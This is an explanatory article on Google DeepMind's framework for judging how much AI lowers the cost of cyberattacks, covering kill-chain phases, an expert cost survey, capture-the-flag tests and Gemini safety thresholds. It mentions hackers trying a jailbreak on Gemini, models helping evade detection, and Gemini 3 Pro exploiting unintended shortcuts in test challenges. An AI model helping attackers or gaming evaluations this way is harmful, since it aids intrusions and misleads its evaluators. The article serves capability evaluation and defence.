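# Google DeepMind's cost-based framework for judging AI cyberattack capabilities

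## Why a hacking test score does not measure risk, and the argument from cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* is a paper on how to judge whether an AI model makes cyberattacks more dangerous. Mikel Rodriguez, Raluca Ada Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first version on 14 March 2025 and the third on 21 April. On 2 April, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) described the work for a general audience in a post on the company's blog, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*.

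The paper's main idea is that an AI model matters to the extent that it lets attackers break into computer systems with less money, skilled labour and time. AI developers already test their models for hacking skill, but Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues think it is often unclear what a defender should do with the results. Their alternative uses a standard way of dividing an attack into phases.

### The seven phases of an attack

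The division comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. "Kill chain" is a military term for a sequence of steps in which one failure interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied it to computer network intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were mainly worried about well-funded groups that repeatedly try the same targets over several years.

One example is the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Senate Commerce Committee staff used press reports and the work of security companies to reconstruct the theft in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They flagged several steps as likely or unconfirmed, and the hedges below are theirs.

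1. Reconnaissance: the attackers research and choose a target. Simple web searches may have told the thieves which firms supplied Target, and files on Target's supplier pages gave away something about the layout of its internal network.
2. Weaponization: they combine malicious code with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in a form they can send. Here it was probably a PDF or a Microsoft Office document.
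3. Delivery: they get the package to the victim. The thieves emailed it to Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing. The malware may have recorded Fazio's passwords, which would have opened Target's billing system to them.
4. Exploitation: the code runs. On Target's tills, malware copied card details out of the machines' memory as customers paid.
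5. Installation: the attackers plant something that lets them stay. The thieves got from the billing system to the tills and to several internal servers, and the committee's staff could not establish how. A default account in a piece of management software may have helped.
6. Command and control: a channel to the outside lets the attackers steer the compromised machines by hand. The thieves had access for over a month, again by an unknown method.
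7. Actions on objectives: they do what they came for. Over two weeks the thieves copied the data to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. They took the records of as many as 110 million customers.

The case fits the model a little loosely, since the thieves broke into two companies and the early phases took place mostly at the contractor. But it shows why defenders like the model. Target's detection software raised alerts when the thieves installed the malware that carried the data out, and nobody acted on them. Stopping the thieves at that point could have kept the card data from being stolen, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

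For finer detail, specialists use ATT&CK, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques attackers use at each stage. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, adds entries on AI-enabled techniques and on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

Google DeepMind built on frameworks like these. Flynn and colleagues note that the frameworks' designers were not thinking of attackers who use AI. MITRE has since begun to address this.

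### What the existing tests leave out

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The most common kind in offensive cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a hidden string, the "flag", in a test system. Producing the string proves that the model got in. Cybench is a widely used set of these challenges from 2024.

Knowledge tests are cheaper to run. They consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about security, which developers can generate in bulk. But a model may have memorised the answers in training, and knowing how an attack works doesn't mean it can carry one out. In uplift studies, people attempt a hacking task with and without a model's help, and researchers compare the results. The fourth kind of test uses a simulated network of several connected machines, where the model has to decide where to go next as well as how to break in.

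Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues object that the usual capture-the-flag challenge includes only one machine or a handful, while a company network may have thousands, and much of an attacker's work is finding out which ones are worth attacking. More realistic tests would help with that, but they would not by themselves resolve the larger objection, which is that the score is hard to use. If a model solves 60% of a set of exploit-writing puzzles, a security manager cannot tell from this whether to spend next year's budget on email filtering or on network monitoring, and nobody can tell whether to expect 5% more attacks or five times as many.

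The Target theft illustrates how a model's skill can differ from its usefulness to criminals. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, the card-copying malware was a tailored version of a product sold on criminal forums for $1,800 to $2,300. A model that could write such malware flawlessly would have done very well on a malware test, but it would have saved the thieves only a couple of thousand dollars plus the cost of tailoring. They might have gained far more from a model that could find the route from the billing system to the tills, though there is no public figure for that part of the job. Expert opinion about sophistication can't substitute for a price either, because experts disagreed about this malware. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly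 sophisticated".

### The cost collapse argument

Flynn and colleagues therefore propose measuring how a model changes the cost of an attack, meaning the skilled labour and money that an attacker needs for one phase or for the whole attack. Some phases are expensive today, which limits who can attack and how often. If AI suddenly makes such a phase cheap (a "cost collapse"), that limit disappears. They say that lower costs for attackers raise the risk of larger-scale attacks.

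This could happen in two ways, which the paper calls "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift". Capability uplift means an attacker can do something they previously couldn't. Throughput uplift means an attacker who already had the skill can get through more work. Throughput uplift is easy to overlook when reading test scores, because a model that can only do what a competent criminal already does will not look impressive. But it may still let that criminal go after fifty companies in the time that one used to take.

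Thinking about security in terms of the attacker's costs predates worries about AI. Hutchins and colleagues argued that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to make intrusions economical, which gives defenders a chance to stop them. In their illustration, an attacker targets the same organisation three times in seven months, and the defenders have at least one countermeasure in place each time. After the first attempt fails in December, the attacker returns in March with new packaging and a new delivery route but the same exploit, which the defenders have by then seen. The defenders aim to make the attacker change every phase of the intrusion each time, which is expensive.

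Their paper predates current AI models by more than a decade, but its reasoning still applies. If a model can rewrite the malware and set up new infrastructure at almost no cost, attackers no longer need to reuse anything, and what defenders learned from the last attempt becomes less useful. A test of whether the model can break into one machine once would not measure that loss.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues compare the measurement they want to the measurement of inflation. Statistical offices track the cost of living with a fixed basket of typical goods, because no single price is enough. The framework likewise has a basket of typical attack types, such as phishing and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails). The aim is to measure how the cost of this basket changes when attackers have a new model.

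The comparison is useful but has two limits. Statisticians can look up prices in shops, but most of what goes into an attack has no published price, so someone has to estimate it. A fixed basket also misses substitution. Shoppers switch to whatever has become cheap, and attackers presumably do too, so an attack type that was too rare to include in the basket could become common because of AI.

### Four premises and four stages

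The argument rests on four premises. The numbering is this reference's own; the paper does not set them out as a list.

1. High costs at some phases now hold back serious attacks.
2. Suitable tests can show whether AI lowers those costs.
3. When those phases become cheaper, the whole attack becomes much cheaper.
4. Cheaper attacks mean more attacks, or more harm.

All four premises must be true for the conclusion to follow, and they are different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is about the present, and it would be false if attackers are restrained mostly by something such as fear of arrest or lack of interest. A later survey of experts on attack costs is relevant to part of it. Premise 2 is about test design. Premise 3 is close to arithmetic once the costs are known. Premise 4 is about how people behave, so no test of an AI model can establish it. Estimating how much harm would follow requires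 a model of expected harm (the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up).

The framework has four stages. The authors first use records of past incidents and of attempts to misuse AI to assemble the basket, choosing attack types that are common, do serious damage and look likely to benefit from AI. They then identify the bottlenecks in each attack type, the phases that are a major hurdle for the attacker. For each bottleneck, they design tests that measure proxies for cost, such as the time a task takes, the success rate and how easily the model can repeat the task against other targets. Finally, they run the tests and combine the results into a cost differential score, an overall measure of how much the model lowers attack costs. The score may give more weight to the more common or more critical attacks.

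One of the selection criteria weakens the comparison to inflation. Choosing attack types because AI seems likely to help with them will probably make the score overstate AI's effect on the average attack, just as filling a price index with goods whose prices seem about to fall would make it a poor measure of the cost of living. Overstating the effect may be the right way to err in an early warning system.

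### An earlier cost model

Before DeepMind's framework appeared in 2025, Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) had already modelled the cost of an attack phase by phase, using the same seven phases, in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*. They wanted a method for new technology, where there are few past incidents to learn from. The first finding on their workshop slides is that attacks are seldom free. Earlier, in 1998, Meadows had drawn attacks as a series of stages, each coloured by difficulty. Schneier had used attack trees to assign costs to alternative ways of reaching a goal, so that an analyst could find the cheapest.

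Their model works as follows. For each phase, the analyst lists the resources the attacker must have, which may be skills, equipment, software, single items such as a password, or actions such as bribing someone. The attacker needs every resource on the list. Under each resource the analyst then lists alternative ways to get it, of which the attacker needs only one, and gives each alternative a lowest and a highest cost. The cost of the whole attack is a range:

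T = [Σα, Σβ]

Here α is the lowest cost of the cheapest alternative for a resource, and β is the highest cost of the most expensive alternative. The sums cover all resources in all seven phases.

The worked example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system. Tampering with the ship's displayed position could lead to a collision. In the reconnaissance phase, the attacker needs a working copy of the system to study. A software simulation is relatively cheap, while a hardware unit costs $10,000 to $30,000, which is one reason the total has such a wide range. The delivery phase is expensive because the system has no connection to outside networks, so someone has to get onto the bridge or bribe a person who can.

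The formula makes premise 3 easy to check. If a phase accounts for a fifth of an attack's total cost and AI cuts the cost of that phase by 90%, the attack becomes 18% cheaper. AI can halve the total only if the phases it makes cheaper originally accounted for at least half of it. Premise 3 therefore holds only if costs are concentrated in a few phases or AI helps with many phases at once.

Adding up costs can also understate a model's effect, because the attacker needs every resource. Someone who cannot get aboard the ship gains nothing from free reconnaissance. But if the missing resource is expert knowledge of the chart system and a model supplies it, an attack that was impossible for this person becomes possible at some cost, and a percentage saving does not describe that change well.

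The researchers estimated the costs of the ship attack themselves, because the earlier demonstration on which they loosely based the example did not include costs. They assign each cost range a confidence value between 0 and 1, average these values within each resource, and then multiply the averages across resources. Overall confidence therefore falls sharply as the number of resources grows. Ten resources at 0.8 each give about 0.11. The value for the ship attack was very low, and the researchers say it would have been much higher for one specific make of chart system.

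Haga and colleagues found their approach most accurate for specific attacks and more limited where an attack could take many different routes. This limitation matters for Google DeepMind's framework because its basket contains broad categories like "malware" and "phishing". Haga and colleagues also suspected that the seven phases suit malware better than other attacks, and suggested different sets of stages for social engineering (tricking people), denial of service and code injection. Google DeepMind includes all three in its basket but estimates their costs using the original seven phases.

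The 2020 paper is also relevant to premise 4. Cost models of this type usually assume a rational attacker, who attacks only when it is profitable and picks the most profitable method. Under that assumption, a fall in cost leads almost automatically to more attacks. The researchers tried to predict who would carry out an attack by matching its cost to what different kinds of criminal could afford, but this did not work very well, because the wealthiest attacker is not always the most likely one. They added time, technical skill, willingness to break the law and inside access as further filters. They left out motive, leaving it to be settled case by case.

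## How the paper estimates what attacks cost

Haga and colleagues priced one attack on one ship's chart system. Rodriguez and colleagues needed a set of attacks to track and some idea of where the money and labour go in each. Their cost estimates come from ten security experts at Google and are relevant to premise 1 (high costs at some phases hold back serious attacks) and premise 3 (when those phases become cheaper, the whole attack becomes much cheaper).

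### The records of AI misuse

The paper starts from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Much of the public information on such attempts comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which covers government-backed users of Google's Gemini chatbot. The group's analysts matched hackers they already tracked by other means to Gemini accounts, then reviewed the prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. They found hacking groups from more than 20 countries, with the heaviest use from Iran and China.

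Most of the requests were mundane. For reconnaissance, hackers asked about American military organisations and IT providers. For weaponization, they asked for publicly available malware to be rewritten in another programming language. Once inside a network, they asked for things like a script to copy emails out of a Gmail account. The analysts thought the Chinese groups behaved much like IT administrators trying to automate routine tasks.

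These records show where attackers tried AI, but not how much it saved them. One group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety rules) and asked for a denial-of-service tool. Gemini refused and the group gave up, so the attempt saved them nothing. Other requests may have saved an afternoon or a week. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers were making existing phases more efficient without developing new capabilities, which the framework calls throughput uplift. Joyce reported that Google's own defenders wrote incident summaries 51% faster with Gemini, but there was no such figure for attackers.

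Counting prompts can also mislead about which phases are expensive, because people ask a chatbot the questions it answers well, and these may concern work that was already cheap. The records also cover only the groups that Google recognises, and only their use of Gemini. Russian hackers made little use of Gemini, but they may have been using something else.

Attackers' use of AI has also changed since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in November that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026 the group described language models as essential to government-backed hackers for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described use on an industrial scale. Rodriguez and colleagues meant the basket to evolve,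 and on this evidence a basket built on the early records needs updating.

### Seven attack types

The authors combined the misuse records with data on actual incidents. The main source was Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. They also used security companies' reports and a database of significant incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They then selected seven types of attack based on how common each one is, how much damage it does and how likely AI is to help with it.

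| Attack type | What the attacker does | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks someone into opening a malicious file or link, or giving up a password | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Plants harmful software, such as ransomware | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it fails | Dyn, 2016 |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts traffic between two parties | Superfish adware, 2015 |
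| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk data breach, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code in a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers | Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

The attack types overlap, which is awkward for a measure modelled on a price index, where each item is counted once. Stuxnet was both malware and a zero-day attack, and the paper's examples of phishing include a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot. An AI model that is good at writing malware could therefore lower the cost of several attack types at the same time.

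The authors first looked for bottlenecks by reading Mandiant's reconstructions of how attacks unfolded. The bottlenecks they list for a zero-day attack include finding the flaw, writing an exploit that works reliably on different systems, and attacking before the software's maker releases a fix. Those for denial of service include generating enough traffic and hiding where it comes from. Beside each list, the authors list ways AI might help, which are mostly guesses. Neither list includes costs. An earlier version of the paper seems to stop there, and the authors appear to have added the expert survey in revision.

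### The expert survey

For the survey, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They concede that judging impact is subjective. Companies may overstate their losses, since some of the lost revenue only moves elsewhere, while damage to suppliers and customers is easy to underestimate.

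Two of the thirteen were attacks on infrastructure: Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Three were destructive or ransomware attacks: WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Four were espionage: SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft and the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The other four were data breaches at Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.

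Ten offensive security experts at Google each estimated the cost of two attacks. For every phase, they read a detailed description of what the attackers had done and achieved. They estimated how many days a median-skilled Google security expert would need to do the same without AI, and what the attacker would have to spend on things like hardware. Like Haga and colleagues, they gave ranges, and they rated their confidence in each estimate as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, to exclude the cost of the original attackers' mistakes. The authors priced labour at $500,000 a year.

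Two experts independently estimated the cost of seven of the attacks, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their own figures. The other six attacks had one estimator each, and a second expert commented anonymously.

The authors count a phase as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
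|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponization stands out for its cost of $206,700, which would pay for about five months of one expert's time if it were all labour. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the data breaches than in the other attacks.

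Most of the work of preparing an exploit falls under weaponization, so the table's low figure for exploitation doesn't mean that finding and using software flaws is cheap.

The 10% rule is also quite lenient. Even if all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck, so every attack must have at least one. The thirteen attacks had 34 bottlenecks in total. Premise 1 depends on a stronger claim, that the cost of these phases deters attackers.

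### What the averages cover

It is unclear which attacks the averages include. One version of the paper gives nearly the same percentages and labels them as averages over the attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. That label can't be right for delivery, installation, or command and control, because their averages are below the 10% a phase must reach to count as a bottleneck. The seven shares also add up to 100.5%, which is about what they would total if each were an average over all the attacks. The rest of this calculation assumes that they are, so its results are an inference.

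If all thirteen attacks went into the averages, the two figures for actions on objectives reveal the share for SolarWinds:

13 × 17.6% − 12 × 11.0% ≈ 97%

Nearly all of the SolarWinds attack's cost fell in its last phase. (If the average covered only ten attacks, the figure would be 77%.) The intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management product, then spied on selected customers. The experts presumably thought the spying would take far more labour than the break-in.

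The same method puts that last phase at about $6.6 million and the whole SolarWinds attack at about $6.8 million. That is more than the combined cost of the other twelve attacks, which would average about $340,000 each. Without SolarWinds, the actions on objectives phase drops from first to fifth in average dollar cost.

### From cheaper phases to a cheaper attack

With shares of cost in hand, premise 3 becomes a calculation. Let s be a phase's share of the total cost and r the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes. The whole attack then becomes cheaper by a factor of

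F = 1 / (1 − Σ s·r)

where the sum runs over the seven phases. Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

Suppose AI makes phases completely free, starting with the most expensive by average share.

| Free phases | The attack becomes cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | 1.6 |
| Also reconnaissance | 2.2 |
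| Also actions on objectives | 3.6 |
| Also exploitation | 5.6 |
| Also delivery | 10.5 |

A tenfold cut, which an earlier Google DeepMind safety framework used as a threshold, therefore requires the five costliest phases to be free, which is a generous assumption. If AI instead made weaponization ten times cheaper, the whole attack would become cheaper by a factor of 1.5. Making all five phases ten times cheaper would raise that factor to 5.4. On these averages, a model would have to be good at most of the work in an attack, not just one phase, to produce a cost collapse.

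But weaponization's share of the cost varies widely between attacks. If one attack has no weaponization cost and another spends 72% of its total on it, the average share is 36%, close to the survey's figure. Making weaponization free would leave the first attack's cost unchanged and make the second 3.6 times cheaper. Attackers who can choose will move to the second, so the average understates what the change is worth to them. In the survey, weaponization was a bottleneck in nine attacks and made up less than 10% of the cost in the other four. If the averages cover all thirteen, weaponization must have averaged about half the cost of those nine, so making it free would make them roughly twice as cheap. For SolarWinds, it would save at most 3%.

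The result also depends on the averaging method. The factor of 1.6 for free weaponization weights every attack equally, regardless of its cost. Adding up dollars across all thirteen attacks gives 1.3, because SolarWinds accounts for most of the total. Excluding SolarWinds from that sum gives between 2.5 and 3. None of these is the correct figure for AI's effect on attack costs in general, and anyone calculating a cost differential score would have to choose one kind of average.

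### How far to trust the estimates

The panel was small, with ten people from one company. The second opinions help, but they came from colleagues with similar training, and experts who revise their figures after reading each other's tend to agree more than they otherwise would. Attackers' costs are hard to estimate in any case. In *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, Haga and colleagues acknowledged that information about attackers tends to be a best guess. They added that a wide range of costs need not mean a poor estimate, because the same attack can be done crudely or with great care. The survey's published averages no longer show those ranges. The survey is more reliable for comparing phases, which is mainly how Rodriguez and colleagues use it, because an expert who overestimates every cost by 50% still gets each phase's share right.

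A less obvious problem is that the experts estimated the cost of a route they already knew would work, since they had read what the attackers did in each phase. Real attackers also incur costs from targets that lead nowhere and exploits that fail. The survey's totals are therefore probably too low, and they may understate the cost of reconnaissance in particular, because much of reconnaissance is finding out which routes don't work.

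Rodriguez and colleagues used the median Google expert as the standard attacker so that estimates for different attacks would be comparable. That is reasonable, but the expert is an odd stand-in for a criminal, since both skill and salary affect labour's share of the cost. If a phase needs 100 days of work and $10,000 of equipment, labour makes up 95% of the cost for an expert paid $500,000 for a year of 250 working days. For someone who earns $50,000 a year and works just as fast, it makes up 67%. AI that replaced the labour but not the equipment would cut the cost by a factor of 21 for the Google expert and three for the other attacker. A less skilled attacker would need more days, raising labour's share again, and might not manage some phases at all.

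The survey also doesn't estimate what the attacks in the basket cost. The basket contains broad types of attack, many of them everyday ones, while the survey covers thirteen of the worst incidents in recent history. Only WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet appear in both, and none of the thirteen was mainly a denial-of-service attack. The inflation comparison therefore lacks its starting prices. For example, the survey doesn't show what an ordinary phishing campaign costs, or how much cheaper AI has made it. There is still a decent argument for studying the worst cases, since a developer worried about severe harm should want to know what severe attacks cost.

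The survey covers the time and money an attack takes but leaves out risk. *Talking a different language* (Derbyshire, Green and Hutchison, 2021) counts all three as costs to the attacker. Leaving out risk is defensible if the aim is to compare how much work different phases take, and Google employees have no special insight into how criminals weigh the chance of prison. But it may overstate the savings to an attacker. If the risk of getting caught matters as much to an attacker as time and money combined, making weaponization free cuts the total cost by 18% rather than 36%. AI might also change the risk, for instance by helping attackers hide their tracks or work with fewer accomplices, and the survey would miss that.

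The more basic difficulty for premise 1 is that all thirteen attacks happened, so their costs did not stop the attackers. Evidence that costs deter attackers would have to come from attacks that someone considered but dropped as too expensive, and those leave few records. The totals don't look prohibitive either. By the calculation above, the twelve attacks other than SolarWinds would cost an average of $340,000, less than a year's pay for one of these experts. Any government or successful criminal gang could afford that.

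An attacker with $340,000 may still be unable to hire someone who can do the work, because few people have the skills and fewer will use them for a criminal. If that shortage is what limits attacks, premise 1 could hold for attackers with money but no experts, and AI that replaces the experts would help them a great deal. The survey can't confirm this, because its hypothetical attacker is already an expert.

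## What the tests measured, and how Google DeepMind uses them

Premise 2 is that suitable tests can show whether AI makes the expensive phases of an attack cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues commissioned 50 challenges for this purpose from Pattern Labs, a company that tests the security skills of AI models. The challenges are private and don't copy public competitions, because solutions to public puzzles may be in a model's training data.

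### The 50 challenges

All 50 tests are capture-the-flag challenges. In some, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or application. In others, it has to carry out an operation without setting off the monitoring software that companies run on their computers. The most complex ones simulate a network of machines, where the model has to explore, make a plan and change it as the situation develops.

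For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and a tool for running commands. It could run up to 30 commands, one at a time, and it succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, in the command's output or in the model's own text. Experts sorted the challenges into four levels. Two "strawman" challenges only check that the model can follow simple instructions. Someone with limited security experience should be able to solve the eight easy ones. The 28 medium challenges take several steps, such as combining two flaws, and the 12 hard ones can be difficult even for experienced practitioners.

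Thirty commands is little work compared with a full attack phase. In the expert survey, weaponization for a major attack cost about as much as five months of an expert's time. The challenges therefore test short pieces of a phase, and someone would still have to judge how much of the phase's cost those pieces represent.

The number of challenges in each phase doesn't match its share of the cost either. The paper lists 32 representative challenges by phase, and the other 18 are variants of these. Eight of the 32 belong to exploitation and only four to weaponization, although in the survey, weaponization made up 36% of the cost and exploitation 10%. The team probably worked from its first lists of bottlenecks, which didn't include costs. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because a challenge filed under exploitation can require writing an exploit, which mostly fell under weaponization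 in the survey.

### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

The paper's results are for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and are now of historical interest. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It did best at operational security (staying hidden), with a success rate of 40%. Its success rates in reconnaissance, vulnerability exploitation and malware development were between 6.25% and 30%.

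The first version of the paper reported 12 successes in total, but its table of successes fits 11, as do the success rates by skill of 40%, 30%, 11.11% and 6.25%. If each challenge counts towards only one skill, these rates correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, or 11 successes in 50 challenges. The only other split that adds up to 50 challenges gives 10 successes.

An earlier version also reports that the model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 individual attempts. If the attempts were spread evenly, at about 25 per challenge, the model succeeded about three quarters of the time on the challenges it solved at least once. It solved none of the 12 hard challenges.

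Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or help much with a high-impact one. They also concluded, from these results and the misuse records, that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale but was not enabling disruptive change.

### Is AI good at staying hidden?

The paper claims that existing tests neglect evasion in favour of finding and exploiting flaws. This seems right, and the new challenges partly correct that neglect. The paper also claims that AI shows particular promise at avoiding detection, but the evidence for this is thin. The six successes behind the 40% came on variants of just two tasks. A model that can do one task can often do a slightly altered version too, so these six successes are much weaker evidence than six on unrelated tasks would be.

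Even if AI is good at evasion, there is little reason to worry about it on cost grounds, because the skill mostly applies to the later phases, after the attacker is inside. Installation and command and control together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost in the survey, so making both free would make an attack only 1.1 times cheaper.

But this calculation leaves out failed attacks. An attacker who spends C on each attempt and succeeds with probability p pays an average of C/p per success. If better evasion raises p from 20% to 40%, a successful attack costs half as much, even though no phase has become cheaper. Detection can also waste the work done in earlier phases, since defenders who catch an intrusion learn about the exploit and the infrastructure behind it. Some evasion also happens during weaponization, the most expensive phase, when attackers disguise their malware before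 sending it.

The reply is good, and the records of misuse give it some support, since some of the requests were attempts to reverse engineer software that detects intruders. But the survey measured only the cost of attacks that had worked. To estimate the value of evasion, researchers would also need to know how often attacks fail because defenders notice them and how often AI would have prevented that, neither of which can be estimated from two tasks in a simulated environment.

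### Solve rates and savings

The framework called for measuring time, repeatability and the expertise a model's user needs, as well as success rates. The published results record only whether and how often the model succeeded, not how much time or money it saved.

The paper also leaves out the final step that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, which was to combine the measurements into a cost differential score. It prints only a heatmap, with no scores. To calculate a score, they would have needed the fraction of each phase's cost that the model removes, which is the r in the formula for the cost of a whole attack. A solve rate can't replace r. Suppose a model solves three tasks out of ten. If those three take an expert an hour each and the other seven take 40 hours each, the model has saved three hours out of 283, or about 1%.

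If the team had known how long human experts took on the same challenges, it could at least have said how many hours of expert work the model had replaced. The paper shows that tests can cover many phases of an attack, but premise 2 remains a proposal.

### The key skills benchmark

Google DeepMind uses the challenges to decide how to release its Gemini models. The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Alert thresholds are lower, and a model that crosses one may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

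Google DeepMind's main evidence on cyberattacks is the key skills benchmark, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) traces to the cost framework. The benchmark covers reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. The company dropped its other cyber tests because they added little information. It says it wants to estimate how much, on average, a model would reduce costs for people attempting high-impact attacks.

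The original 50 challenges are the first part of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. In two cases, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps than earlier models and had extra tools, including web search, and Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison. More attempts can't explain the rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model had fewer per challenge (75, down from 100).

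With the first set nearly all solved, the company turned to 13 harder challenges from the same supplier that simulate whole attacks. A model might have to research a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind therefore concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical capability level, and released it with safeguards.

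A score of 0 out of 13 is reassuring about attackers with no skills of their own, because a single step the model can't do stops them. It is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers. If a model can do all of an attack except one step that accounts for a tenth of the cost, a competent criminal can do that step by hand. The attack becomes ten times cheaper, yet the model still scores zero. A cost-based assessment would need to report how far the model got in each challenge and how much expert work remained. Google DeepMind expects that partial automation could reduce the resources an attack takes.

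The company has some of the missing numbers. Its experts estimated how much of each phase in its case studies AI could foreseeably automate, which comes close to the r in the formula. The report mentions the exercise but gives no figures from it. It also says outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than humans at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but doesn't say how much faster.

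### One success is enough

Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds once in 10 to 200 attempts. This is sensible for a safety test because it shows what the model can do at its best, but it also makes the number of challenges solved depend partly on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in 10 attempts, 53% in 75 and 87% in 200.

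The value of such a success depends on where the attacker does the work. Writing an exploit happens mostly on the attacker's own machines, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If each attempt costs $5 and one in 75 succeeds, a working exploit costs $375 on average, while a Google expert on $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day. An unreliable model could therefore save an attacker a lot of money on weaponization, provided the attacker can tell a working exploit from a broken one.

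Failure is riskier inside a victim's network. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, an attacker who fails 74 times before succeeding has about a 2% chance of going unnoticed. Attackers who don't care which company they hit can spread their failures over many companies, which is one reason an unreliable model may help ordinary criminals more than spies.

A single solve count doesn't distinguish between these situations. Google DeepMind could show the difference by publishing the success rate and cost per attempt for each challenge, and it must already have most of that data. Even then, the challenges would probably overstate the savings somewhat, because each one is guaranteed to have a way in, which a real target may not have.

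### From a tenfold saving to severe harm

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for cyber capabilities while the tests were getting harder. Under version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut the resources they take by a factor of ten or more. Under version 3, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 22 September, a model reaches it if it gives enough help with such attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

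The old threshold matched the cost framework closely, and anyone with a figure for each phase could have worked out whether a model met it. But it was arbitrary, because a twofold saving on an attack that thousands of criminals want to carry out might matter much more than a tenfold saving on one that hardly anyone wants to carry out. The new wording avoids this problem by defining the threshold directly in terms of harm. However, the decision now depends on premise 4, that cheaper attacks lead to more attacks or more harm, and the threshold no longer contains a number that outsiders could check.

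A change of this kind can affect whether a model reaches an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the old rules, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new rules, which Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it.

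Like its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has since added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones.

### Gemini 4 and the attackers of 2026

Google released its next generation, Gemini 4 Argon, more cautiously, giving it first to a selected group of cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release on 1 October. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. Finding an unknown flaw in real software is closer to what attackers pay for than finding a flag in a test, though the cost comparison would still need to include false leads and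 human time.

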